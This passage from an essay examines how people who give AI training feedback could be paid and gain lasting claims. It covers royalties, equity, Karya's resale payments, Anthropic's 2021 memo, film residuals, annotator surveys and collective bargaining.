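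In theory, payments can even increase displacement. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, modelled a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated work trained on it. In their model, either of two creators can leave and take her training data with her. If the platform pays nothing for the data, it has to price creators' work so that even the lower-quality creator sells enough to stay. If it has to share its AI revenue, that creator will stay even without sales. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work, and customers who would have bought hers use the AI instead. The AI's price and quality are the same in both cases. Sharing the revenue leaves both creators better off but consumers worse off.

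This result mostly doesn't carry over to alignment feedback, because a developer doesn't usually sell its lawyers' services alongside its model, and lawyers who have signed away their rubrics can't take them back. But it does show that a payment can compensate people for losing customers without preventing the loss. A lawyer who wants to keep practising may not consider a royalty an adequate substitute.

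### Is giving feedback work?

In *Is Data Labor?* (2024), Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, examines whether users' data should count as labour. Jonker distinguishes the everyday idea of work from the reasons societies have labour laws.

He illustrates the everyday idea with two people playing the video game *Call of Duty* when their families call them to dinner. Joti, an investment analyst, is playing to relax. If she says she is busy, her spouse can reply that she is only playing a game. Johan is a professional player practising the same manoeuvre. His spouse can complain that he is working at dinnertime but can't deny that he is working. We usually give work priority over other activities and, because it takes effort, think it deserves pay and recognition. Most users aren't working in this sense when they produce data. A professor who types a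 query into a search engine is working for the university, and few people would say she is also working for the search engine.

Posner, in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*, gives a reason to distrust our judgements about what counts as work. An amateur softball player in a park does much the same thing as a professional, but we call one play and the other work. Women's work in the home went unpaid for similar reasons. Posner thinks technology companies benefit from a similar custom, because they pay the people they hire to label photographs but give users who also improve their AI only the service.

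Jonker does not think the everyday idea settles the matter either. Labour law exists largely because workers bargain from a weak position. Most people need a steady income, a firm can usually replace one worker more easily than the worker can replace the job, and employment contracts let the employer decide a lot. Users are in a similar position. Almost everyone online gives up data, a platform loses little when one person leaves, and its terms often let it reuse data for purposes nobody has yet thought of. For Jonker, this is a good reason to regulate data as labour, whatever we call it. Kim and Vincent, in *Are We Horses?* (2026), similarly describe everyday clicking and scrolling as a "thin form of labor" and argue that the fairness of the terms matters more than who owns the data.

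Jonker's reasoning offers little support for individual lasting claims. He discusses a proposal to treat users as investors, with something like equity in the companies that use their data. He argues that people would probably sell or give away such rights and end up roughly where they started, unless a union or a trust coordinated them. He also doubts that breaking up large companies would be enough, because even a small platform can do without any one user. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put more hope in competition.

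Jonker was writing mainly about users, and the answer may differ for paid annotators. An annotator sets aside time, follows instructions and often depends on the income, so she is working on either understanding of work. But this mainly entitles her to what labour law gives other workers, such as minimum pay and the right to organise.

Ordinary users have a weaker claim to payment, because a click takes little effort and they may benefit when the product improves. Requiring companies to pay them might also achieve very little. Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018) considers a monopoly that charges for its service. Suppose a chatbot is worth $25 a month to a user, and giving feedback costs her $5 in inconvenience and lost privacy. The company can charge $20. If a law makes it pay her $3 for the feedback, it can raise its price to $23, leaving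 her no better off. Competition would limit such price rises. Where the service is free, the payment works more like a minimum wage, which can help users but may lead the company to collect less data.

The stronger reason to give annotators a lasting claim is that developers can keep reusing their work. A developer that owns a set of comparisons can use it to train several models, including some that nobody had planned when the annotators agreed to the price. A contract could instead cover one model and require a further payment for each later one, much like film actors' residuals. These payments might be small, since comparisons become less useful as models change. Rubrics may stay useful for longer, so the experts who write them would probably gain more than routine annotators.

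## Royalty, equity and worker-owned schemes

A developer that wanted to keep paying contributors could give them part of the model, part of its profits, or a further fee whenever somebody reuses their work. In 2017, three researchers proposed giving contributors part of the model, and in 2021 an internal memo at Anthropic set out a version of profit sharing. Karya, an Indian nonprofit, already pays some of its workers again when it resells their data. Film and television unions have collected repeat payments for decades.

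| Scheme | Who qualifies | What triggers payment | Who bears the loss if it fails | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-owned model | Workers who train it | The model earns money | Workers, who gave up some pay | No known payments |
| Anthropic memo | People whose data trains the model | The model makes a profit | Investors; contributors get no payment | Nothing |
| Karya | Workers who build a dataset | Another customer buys the dataset | Karya and its donors; workers keep their wages | About $116,000 by 2023 |
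| Residuals | Performers, writers and directors under union contracts | Reuse of the film or programme | Producers and investors; performers keep their pay | Routine payments |

### Workers who own the model

The proposal closest to alignment feedback comes from a four-page conference paper, *Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence* (Sriraman, Bragg and Kulkarni, 2017). It suggests that people who produce training data on online marketplaces should earn ownership of the system they train. They would accept less money at first, so the customer would need less cash to get the model trained. Later, they would draw a royalty from a tool that might replace them.

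In effect, the workers would become investors. Suppose the data work for a model would normally cost $1 million. If workers accept 25% less, the project needs only $750,000 in cash, and the workers have put in the other $250,000, which they lose if nobody ever pays to use the model.

The 25% figure comes from a survey by Sriraman and colleagues, who found workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk willing to give up that share of their earnings for an investment in a system's future performance. Meade's argument about risk suggests that workers would be unwise to make this trade, and many of these workers had little to spare. About half of those on the platform made less than $5 an hour, according to a 2016 Pew Research Center study that Co-op News cited in its report on the proposal. Someone earning $5 an hour would give up $1.25 of it. If the stake had a one-in-ten chance of paying anything, it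 would have to pay $12.50 per hour worked for the worker to break even on average.

The survey is weak evidence that workers would accept a real offer. Sriraman and colleagues' abstract omits the number of respondents and the wording of the question, so the 25% could be an average or a figure the researchers suggested. Respondents also risked no money by agreeing to a hypothetical investment, and they may have imagined a more profitable system than a cooperative could build.

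Some workers might have accepted the pay cut without a stake. At the elasticity that Dube and colleagues estimated for Mechanical Turk, a 25% pay cut would drive away only about 3% of workers. Part of the stated willingness could therefore reflect a lack of better options. A stronger test would offer people real tasks at either $10 an hour or $7.50 plus a stake, and randomly vary the terms of the stake.

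Sriraman and colleagues identified three unsolved problems: finding customers for the trained models, financing the training, and paying workers fairly for what each contributed. Financing has probably become harder since 2017. Computing for a large language model costs far more than feedback, so annotators who gave up a quarter of their pay would cover only a small part of the total cost.

A cooperative could more realistically own something smaller, such as a reward model for one profession or a library of rubrics, and license it to several developers. Tax lawyers, for example, could write rubrics together and divide the licence fees. Their cooperative would resemble the professional firms in which Hansmann finds most employee ownership. The lawyers would also bear the loss if no developer wanted the rubrics.

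### Anthropic's 2021 memo

In the summer of 2021, a few months after Anthropic was founded, a memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among its leaders. It became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. RadicalxChange, an organisation that campaigns for paying data producers, gives the fullest account of the memo in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). It thanked Glen Weyl, one of the economists behind "data as labour", for feedback on the essay.

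According to this account, the memo's author thought large companies were using many people's labour to train AI, keeping the profits and "in the long run making the human labor obsolete". If nothing changed, the author expected AI companies to become less popular but keep taking data, creators to restrict access to their work, and governments to crack down, probably on AI in general.

One proposed remedy was to treat a trained model as a kind of company. People whose data trained it would hold equity in proportion to their contribution and receive a fraction of the profits. The author called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, and it would later become a norm and eventually a legal right.

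RadicalxChange has given two accounts of who wrote the memo. In March 2026, *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In the later essay, RadicalxChange says it does not know who the author was, and quotes Amodei only from notes in the margins. The later account seems more reliable because it separates the memo from the comments on it. If it is right, some words that the March announcement attributes to Amodei, such as the aim "to artfully counter the concentration of wealth", may be someone else's. The court record would settle the matter, but it is hard to search. *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), issued in January by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required the parties to refile many exhibits publicly, but none of the judge's brief descriptions clearly matches this memo.

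The margin notes show that senior people took the idea seriously. Amodei thought that companies and data producers might eventually reach such an arrangement, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and hoped to avoid that conflict by proposing the arrangement at the start. Andy Jones, a researcher, compared data to farming and forestry, where many suppliers provide an essential input and, in RadicalxChange's summary, market structures prevent any one buyer from taking all the value.

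RadicalxChange says no AI company has built or publicly proposed the scheme, and it attributes this to competition, since a company that pays for its data is at a disadvantage if its competitors train on the same material for free.

This explanation fits web text much better than feedback. Developers already pay for most of their feedback, and one developer can't just download another's private comparisons. A developer that added a royalty to the usual wage would still have higher costs than its competitors, but it might attract better experts, as companies hope to do when they offer shares to staff. So the memo's plan might be easier to start with annotators than with writers, although its author worried mainly about creators walling off their work.

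A law could remove the competitive disadvantage by making every developer pay. IP Helpdesk (2025) reported that an Indian committee had proposed a compulsory licence for copyrighted training material, under which developers would owe a share of revenue once they commercialised an AI tool. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* defends a similar levy on the grounds that voluntary deals pay only people who have exclusive rights and the power to negotiate. Most annotators have neither, so the same argument applies to them. But these proposals use copyright to decide whom to pay, so a law for annotators would need another test, such as a record of accepted work.

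The memo's plan also depends on what counts as a model's profit. Suppose a model brings in $500 million, costs $200 million to run and cost $250 million to train. Its profit is $50 million, and contributors with a 10% stake would share $5 million. If the developer also charges $60 million of general research to that model, the model shows a loss and contributors receive nothing. Contributors would need rules about which costs count and someone with the right to check the accounts.

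Anthropic did agree to pay authors in the lawsuit that brought the memo to light, but on very different terms. Seattle DJC's *Anthropic to pay $1.5B to authors* (2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the $1.5 billion settlement, which pays about $3,000 per book. In October the parties expected the first payments to go out in the week of November 23, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). The settlement compensates authors once for pirated copies, not for feedback, and gives them no stake in Claude.

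### Karya's resale royalties

Karya pays people in low-income communities to produce data for technology companies, governments and charities. In 2023, a TIME reporter met villagers in Karnataka who earned about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, for reading sentences aloud in Kannada, their first language. They could also earn a 50% bonus for accurate recordings. If Karya resold the recordings, it would divide all the revenue among the people who made them, according to the hours each had worked.

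Karya's chief executive, Manu Chopra, explains how workers earn from resales in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025). If Google pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If Microsoft then buys the same dataset for $100, the workers receive all of it, because the first sale has already covered the costs. *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage* (Storyboard18) describes Karya's own licence for this, the Karya Public License. Workers own the data "in principle", but Karya licenses and sells it, so their ownership seems to be mainly a right to be paid.

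By 2023 Karya had distributed $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each, Chopra told TIME. It had paid nearly $800,000 in wages to some 30,000 people. The workers TIME's reporter met in the villages had only just started, so none had received a royalty. More recent royalty totals are hard to find. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* reports that 134,565 workers have joined and that wages to date exceed $3.2 million, but gives no figure for royalties. *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* (Policy Circle, 2026) calls the royalty payments "thin" and adds that companies prefer buying data outright to tracking continuing claims.

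Some of Karya's other aims limit what it can pay in royalties. Nearly 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, a large collection of Indian dialects that Karya helped to build, and its data will be open to everyone. That should help people who speak neglected languages, but customers have little reason to buy a dataset they can download for free.

Some customers also pay to keep a dataset to themselves. Chopra says an exclusive buyer might offer ten times the usual price to make up for the lost resales. If workers still received three-quarters of the price, an exclusive sale at $1,000 would bring them $750 immediately. On the usual terms, they would get $75 from the first sale and $100 from each resale, so it would take seven resales for them to earn more than $750.

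Most alignment feedback is likely to be sold to only one developer. A Kannada recording can help any company that builds speech software, whereas a comparison of model responses is mainly useful for one family of models. A developer may also not want competitors to see its instructions to annotators. Annotators might therefore do better to charge more for exclusivity than to ask for a royalty on unlikely resales.

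Karya's scheme would suit reusable evaluations better, because several developers could use the same questions, or the same expert's rubric, without building on one another's models. Karya's workers now do reinforcement learning and evaluation as well as recording, and in 2025 the organisation collected over 20,000 real-life queries for testing models in Indian languages.

Karya largely avoids the problem of tracing data through a model, because it pays workers when somebody buys the dataset and counts only the hours they worked. Workers therefore benefit from demand for their data, but they get nothing extra if a customer's model becomes very profitable.

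### Cash, royalty or equity

Suppose an annotator can choose between $100 in cash, $75 plus a royalty, and $75 plus equity. The royalty pays her $1 for every $10 million of the model's revenue, and the equity pays her $1 for every $2 million of its profit.

| Offer | The developer abandons the model | Revenue $400m, costs $500m | Revenue $1bn, costs $600m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash | $100 | $100 | $100 |
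| $75 plus royalty | $75 | $115 | $175 |
| $75 plus equity | $75 | $75 | $275 |

If all three outcomes are equally likely, equity pays the most on average, about $142, but leaves her with less than the cash offer in two of the three. The royalty pays about $122 on average and still pays her when a popular model loses money. It is also easier to check, because revenue is harder to dispute than profit.

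A share of revenue still pays little if few people use the model. In 2024 Kapwing, a company that makes online editing software, launched a marketplace where each image model imitated one artist's style and the artist received half the revenue from its use. AI Productivity's *Kapwing Tried Paying Artists AI Royalties. It Lost Money and Few Cared* reports that the marketplace lost money and attracted little interest. Identifying whom to pay was much easier than it would be with alignment feedback, where a developer combines thousands of people's judgements in one model, but the artists still earned very little because their models brought in so little revenue.

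Equity can be worth a lot before a company makes any profit, because investors will pay for profits they expect later. An annotator benefits from this only if she can sell her equity. Neither RadicalxChange's accounts of the memo nor the abstract of the cooperative proposal mentions whether contributors could do so.

If a feedback worker can sell her shares, she may have to do it early and cheaply because she needs the money, as many Russians did with the shares their government gave out in the 1990s. If she can't sell, she may wait years for a dividend and never receive one. A developer could reduce both problems by promising to buy the shares back after a few years at an independently assessed price, though it would need the cash to do so.

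It also matters whether the shares are in the model or the company. Equity in the trained model, as proposed in the memo, becomes worthless when customers move to the next one. Shares in the developer would keep their value through a change of models, and would reward annotators even for later models that make no use of their judgements. But the developer could issue new shares to raise money for computing. If contributors hold 10 of 100 shares and the developer issues another 100 to investors, the contributors' stake falls from 10% to 5%. The investors' money may make the company worth more, so contributors do not necessarily lose, but they will receive a smaller part of any future profit.

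RadicalxChange prefers equity to cash partly because owners are more secure than people who depend on a government transfer. For annotators, the alternative to equity is usually a contract, which can also be secure. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* describes how the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021. A scheme limited to employees would leave out most annotators, so company share schemes would need new rules to include them.

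The same report suggests that a trust could own an AI company permanently and write profit-sharing for employees into its purpose. If the trust included annotators, they could receive money without having shares to sell. An ownership structure that founders can later undo would protect annotators less. Visa, the payment network, started as a cooperative of banks and later passed to investors.

For a routine annotator with no savings, cash is usually the best choice, and a small royalty on top of a full wage is the next best. Equity makes more sense for an expert who can afford to wait and who works with one developer long enough to judge its prospects.

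### Why film residuals are enforceable

Film and television performers can collect residuals even if they own no copyright in the work and their own contracts promise them no revenue, because their union's collective agreement with the producer entitles them to payment. Annotators' lack of copyright would therefore not rule out a similar system.

The unions secure the debt against the film itself. Before a production goes ahead, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, examines who owns, finances and will distribute the film. It asks everyone with rights in the film to sign a security agreement, which gives the union a lien, a claim on the film and its proceeds similar to a mortgage. It may also ask a parent company to guarantee payment. The union then registers its claim with the US Copyright Office to protect it in a bankruptcy or foreclosure, as SAG-AFTRA's *Residuals Reserves and Collection Agreements*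 explains.

A distributor that buys rights in the film signs an assumption agreement to take on the duty to pay residuals. If it refuses, according to SAG-AFTRA's *What Is a Residuals Reserve?*, the union can ask the producer for a cash deposit based on actual or estimated sales of the rights. The Directors Guild of America promises in its own assumption agreement not to use its lien to interfere with distribution as long as the distributor pays on time. This reassures distributors that agreeing to pay directors will not put their business at risk.

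If a producer sells a film to a distributor, spends the money and goes bankrupt, the distributor owes the residuals under these agreements, and the union can pursue the film itself if nobody pays. Otherwise, the performers would have a claim only against a company with nothing left.

Parts of this system would work for AI models. A contract could require anyone who buys or licenses a model to take over the payments, and a developer could set aside a cash reserve for annotators. The lien would be harder to copy, because SAG-AFTRA cannot record an effective one until somebody has registered the film's copyright, and a model's parameters are unlikely to have a copyright to register. Annotators could ask for a claim on the developer's revenue instead, but the developer's lenders might demand to be paid first.

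A film also stays recognisably the same, and the public can see when a channel shows it. A developer can retrain a model, rename it, or use its answers to train another. The contract would have to specify which successors count, and annotators would need an independent auditor to inspect the training records. If the developer published the model's parameters for anyone to download, there would be no distributor to sign an assumption agreement.

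SAG-AFTRA can insist on its terms because producers want to hire its members, but an individual annotator who asked for a lien would probably lose the job to someone who didn't.

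## The case for collective bargaining

Annotators' organisations mostly want to gain bargaining power first, and to use it to improve current pay and conditions rather than to seek a share of a model's future revenue. A platform that can suspend people without explanation could also stop paying them royalties. A worker who can't afford a doctor this year gains little from a payment that might arrive in three years.

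### What annotators ask for

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* ends with a list of what US data workers need. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company, produced the report with the campaign group TechEquity. The report's term "data workers" covers content moderators and search raters as well as people who give alignment feedback. SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* lists eight demands that workers from Kenya and Germany agreed on at a meeting in Nairobi.

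Kenya's Data Labelers Association similarly wants better pay, benefits and mental-health services, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements, as Koebler reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026). It is also pushing for a code of conduct that would give annotators an employment contract, according to AFP (2025), and for collective agreements with the intermediary companies between annotators and developers, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*.

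| | US report | Kenyan and German workers | Data Labelers Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Covers all time worked, including training and looking for tasks | Same standards worldwide; extra for nights, weekends and overtime | "Equitable pay" |
| Employer | Developer shares legal liability with its subcontractors | Employee status and a contract directly with the client | Employment contracts; collective agreements with data companies |
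| Secrecy | Freedom to raise concerns publicly | No secrecy agreements that silence workers | No harsh secrecy agreements |
| Health | Medical and mental-health care | Clinicians available day and night, and support after the job ends | Psychological support |
| Royalties or ownership | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |

Of these, the Kenyan and German workers' demand for pensions and for mental-health support after a worker leaves comes closest to a lasting claim. Both benefits would outlast the job, but neither would depend on how well the model does.

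This shows what organised workers put first. Asked which benefits they wanted, 63% of respondents in the US survey chose paid "wellness time" and 51% chose better health insurance. But the evidence doesn't show that annotators would refuse a royalty. In the 2017 cooperative proposal, workers on Mechanical Turk said they would give up a quarter of their pay for a stake.

### What US data workers reported

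AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. Respondents named 28 employers, most often Scale AI, Welocalize, and the outsourcing companies Telus and GlobalLogic.

The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid. Independent contractors, about a fifth of the sample, earned a median of $20.50 an hour but have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay.

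These wages leave out a lot of time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for waiting. Someone who earns $435 for 29 paid hours and waits another eight unpaid makes about $11.76 an hour. More than half said they weren't paid for taking the tests that qualify them for a job, and 56% of contractors said they weren't paid for training.

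Only 14% of the workers surveyed thought their employer had made it completely clear how well they had to perform to keep the work. About 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. One worker described a colleague who lost access to an account holding nearly $1,000 and regained it two years later. Workers could lose access to royalties paid through the same account in the same way.

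Some of this work pays only if the worker succeeds. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed. Meade argued for paying workers once because a wage spares them the risk, but this tester bore the risk of an impossible task without any share in the model's success.

Many workers also lacked time to do the job well. Of the 69% who had target times, more than half said the targets were often too short to complete a task accurately. One Telus worker said they might be paid for five minutes to check a three-hour video. A later share of revenue would not give workers more time for each task.

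The survey can't show how common these problems are among US annotators generally. People with complaints were more likely to answer, especially through a union's networks, and the union was also recruiting. In Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the union's president calls on data workers to join and win "a real say over our working conditions". Some figures are also weaker than they look. The 87% of respondents reported as "regularly" receiving tasks they aren't trained for include people who receive them about once a month. Only 22 people had worked out their true hourly pay, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

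Respondents particularly valued working from home at hours they chose. A third reported a disability, and several said they couldn't manage an ordinary workplace. A union that traded flexible hours for fixed shifts could leave some of them without work.

### What organising has achieved

Google's search raters, whose judgements of search results resemble alignment feedback, won their first pay rise in 2023 with the union's support. Some went from $10 an hour to $14. In 2024 contractors who write help pages for Google through the consultancy Accenture negotiated a full contract. It guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay, and bans software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements.

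The Data Labelers Association grew out of an exchange with better-organised workers. In *Organizing Across Borders*, its president, Kinyua, recalls meeting content moderators from Essen in August 2024 who had negotiated screen breaks and special glasses to reduce eye strain. The Kenyans decided to register their own organisation, launched it on February 13, 2025, and signed up 339 members in the first week. Kinyua admits that the founders underestimated how much money and staff they would need afterwards, and that publicity does not automatically change anything.

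The association has started with a voluntary code because new laws take time, its vice-president explains in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. He says one employer, CloudFactory, is already willing to offer longer contracts and better pay. A voluntary code is easier to get than a collective agreement, but a company can also drop it more easily.

In late November 2026 more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, an international network of data workers, researchers and campaigners. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that the network plans to offer training, support labour disputes and hold a world congress in autumn 2027. Milagros Miceli, research director at one of the two organisations behind it, complains that data workers work hardest and profit least from the AI boom.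 She calls on them to fight together for pay, protection and respect, not for shares. A philanthropic fund pays for the network, so for now it depends on donors rather than on dues from people earning a few dollars a day.

### Why organising is hard

The first obstacle is **contractor status**. US law protects employees' right to form a union and requires their employer to bargain with it. Contractors have neither protection, so a platform can stop sending tasks to someone who organises. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* supports the PRO Act, a bill that would count more contractors as employees for the purpose of these protections.

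In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted a convention on work arranged through digital platforms. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that it covers data labelling and protects collective bargaining whether or not the worker is an employee. The vote was 406 to 8, with the United States against. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would also let workers ask for a written explanation when an automated decision harms their access to work. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect a year after the second ratification. It also defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making to organise work, so an outsourcing office run by human supervisors may not be covered.

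Even employees have to work out whom to bargain with, because of outsourcing chains. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, links Google and Microsoft to 15 data-work suppliers each. GlobalLogic employs some of Google's raters itself and hires others through at least seven subcontractors. Suppose a developer pays a vendor $22 for an hour of rating. The vendor pays the annotator $15, spends $5 on other costs and keeps $2. If a union wins a $4 hourly rise, the vendor loses $2 an hour unless the developer pays more, and the developer can move the work to a cheaper vendor. Vendors pass this pressure on to workers. One rater recalled a manager telling staff to speed up or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project. The written demands therefore try to bring the developer into the negotiations.

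Secrecy clauses make it harder for workers to find each other and compare terms. GIZ, Germany's development agency, reports in *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) that secrecy agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harm or seeking a remedy. At the launch of Data Workers United, someone asked how to organise where no community existed yet. A colleague from Venezuela advised them to start by talking to others and gathering information, which a strict secrecy clause discourages.

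Developers can also **move the work to another country** or to other workers in the same one. The Data Labelers Association's vice-president says Kenyan employers have little reason to raise pay because they "already have someone in the pipeline" when a worker leaves. A strike in Nairobi puts little pressure on a developer that can send the same comparisons to Manila. The Kenyan and German workers want uniform standards worldwide, but if an hour of rating cost the same in both countries, developers would have less reason to hire Kenyans. A minimum tied to local living costs would reduce that risk. Annotators who judge answers in Swahili or about Kenyan law are harder to replace and could ask for more.

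The last obstacle is **competition law**. A court may regard independent contractors who agree not to work for less than $25 an hour as businesses fixing a price, though employees who made the same agreement would be forming a union. Two federal laws, the Clayton and Norris-LaGuardia Acts, protect workers who bargain together over wages, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) acknowledged that contractors face "a patchwork of cases" on whether this protection covers them.

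In January 2025 the commission sided with the contractors, saying in a policy statement that protection does not depend on whether a company classifies someone as a contractor. *FTC Promotes Unionization of Research Subjects*, from the Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, complains that this would even include people paid to take part in research. Those people are much like the panel members who give alignment feedback. Two commissioners dissented, and the Federalist Society commentary *Parting Shots* argues that the statement contradicts about a hundred years of case law. The statement describes how one agency intends to enforce the law but doesn't bind the courts, so contractors who rely on it are still taking a risk.

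### An exemption modelled on farm cooperatives

Congress could remove the antitrust risk by passing an exemption. RadicalxChange proposes a "safe harbor" for people whose data trains AI. Qualifying groups could form joint negotiating bodies and bargain with the large developers. If the talks stalled, the two sides would go to binding arbitration. Congress would not have to set a price or decide whether training on copyrighted text is legal.

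The model for this kind of bargaining is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922. Dairy farmers often had only one or two buyers within reach, and their milk would spoil if they held out for a better price. The Act lets farmers sell through a joint association that sets one price for all its members. In return, the association must either give each member one vote or limit the dividends it pays on members' capital, and it can't handle more produce for nonmembers than for members. If it raises prices unduly, the Secretary of Agriculture can order it to stop.

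Annotators resemble these farmers in some ways. They are scattered, they sell to a few large buyers, and their comparisons lose value as models change. But the Act only allows farmers to refuse a price together, and does not make anyone negotiate with them. RadicalxChange's arbitration would go considerably further, because even a developer that could wait out a boycott would have to go before an arbitrator.

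The proposal would also need new wording to help annotators. RadicalxChange wrote it for rights holders, such as writers and photographers. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise recommends that Congress consider letting "rights holders" negotiate together over payment. Annotators usually hold no rights in their work, so a law with this wording would probably exclude them. The law could cover them by defining its beneficiaries as people who supply feedback, regardless of who owns it.

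An exemption could do harm if it protected sellers who are already powerful. If only a few dozen specialists can judge answers in their field, they could use it to overcharge. A version of the Secretary of Agriculture's power would guard against this. Routine annotators who face a single buyer have little bargaining power, and a moderate agreed wage, like a minimum wage, could raise both their pay and employment.

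### How a data cooperative would bargain

Suppose 400 nurses set up a cooperative to judge medical answers. Each promises to do this work only through the cooperative and has one vote for its board. The members set minimum terms of $60 an hour, plus a further fee whenever a developer uses the same judgements to train another model. The board takes these terms to several developers. If one offers $45, all 400 nurses refuse, whereas a nurse who refused alone would merely lose the job.

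Once a developer agrees, the cooperative collects the money, keeps part for its costs and pays members for their accepted hours. It can also afford a lawyer to read the contract and an auditor to check which models used the judgements.

The cooperative has to sign its contract before the nurses start work, because under terms like Mechanical Turk's they would have nothing to withhold afterwards. In practice, the cooperative would replace the vendor, and its members could share the vendor's margin. That margin was $2 an hour in the example above, so the developer would still have to fund most of any large pay rise.

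Ordinary users could bargain in a similar way over future conversations. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) urges people who produce information to form industry-wide joint ventures, and its proposal includes user records from chatbots. A users' cooperative could ask its members to opt out of training until the developer agreed to terms. Members would also have to stop clicking thumbs up or down, because those clicks can override the opt-out. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users would hardly notice if 10,000 of them left. The 400 nurses, however, might be a large part of the available supply, at least until the developer recruited elsewhere or used AI feedback instead.

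A cooperative that licenses data can also sell the same work twice, which an ordinary union can't, so its members gain a lasting claim if a second buyer appears. But unless the nurses are the cooperative's employees, their agreement on a joint price may need the exemption.

### Le Monde's journalists

A union can also win a lasting claim without owning any data. The French newspaper Le Monde gives its staff journalists a yearly bonus totalling 25% of its revenue from licensing deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, as Brooker reported in *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (2026). If the deals brought in €4 million a year (an invented figure), splitting the 25% equally among 570 newsroom staff would give each about €1,750.

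Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, found that only 7 of 24 major data deals paid the people who created the material. They attribute Le Monde's revenue sharing to union leverage. But the newspaper's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, told Brooker that "we have decided to share" the revenue with the newsroom.

French law probably helped. It gives publishers "neighbouring rights", which entitle them to payment when online services reuse their articles, and journalists are due an "appropriate and equitable" share, a phrase Le Monde used when it announced the OpenAI deal in 2024. A commission that includes publishers and journalists' unions can rule on that share. The union was therefore bargaining over the size of a payment that the law already required in some form.

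Annotators have no such right, and the deals concern articles rather than feedback, with the Perplexity deal not covering training at all. But the same method of payment could work for annotators. Nobody at Le Monde has to trace which article improved which model, because the agreement gives a fixed percentage to a known group of people. Annotators could ask for the same from a vendor that licenses one dataset to several developers. Most vendors have no licensing income because the client owns the work, so their annotators would have to negotiate a share with the developer.

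An agreement for annotators would also have to cover people who leave. US survey respondents had typically been with their employer for a year, so a bonus for current staff would miss many of those whose judgements were still in use. In a case about journalists at the publisher Publihebdos, documented by the French Ministry of Culture, the commission received a request to set aside former employees' shares and look for those employees. A union that expects AI to replace its members' feedback has a reason to seek such terms while developers still need its members.

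### Bargaining over what to reward

Annotators' instructions are part of their working conditions, so a union strong enough to change the time limits could also try to change the instructions. Such changes would sometimes benefit users. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. It then told them to rate the parts they understood, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A union that won back the right to skip such answers would probably make the feedback more accurate.

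At other times members and users would want different things. For example, a radiologists' union that supplied nearly all the feedback on medical scans could demand instructions that favour answers referring the patient to a radiologist, even when the scan is clearly normal. The model would learn to recommend needless appointments, and the union's members would get more work. The motive is realistic, since 52% of respondents in the US survey believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs.

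Members might also bargain over moral concerns. An Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they regretted contributing to warfare and a "police state". Union members could together refuse to reward answers that help the military. Many people would approve, but nobody outside the union would have had a vote on that decision.

None of the demands in the table goes this far. The developer isn't neutral either when it writes the instructions alone, because it may profit from answers that flatter users or keep them talking. A union might restrain it. But the two sides could also make a deal that harms users, in which the union accepts lower pay in return for instructions that protect its members' jobs.

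A contract could reduce the danger by letting the union negotiate pay, time, training and the right to refuse a task, while the developer kept control of what counts as a good answer. If the two sides agreed to change that standard, they could publish the change. The division would not always be clear, since annotators who refuse whole categories of task also affect what the model learns.

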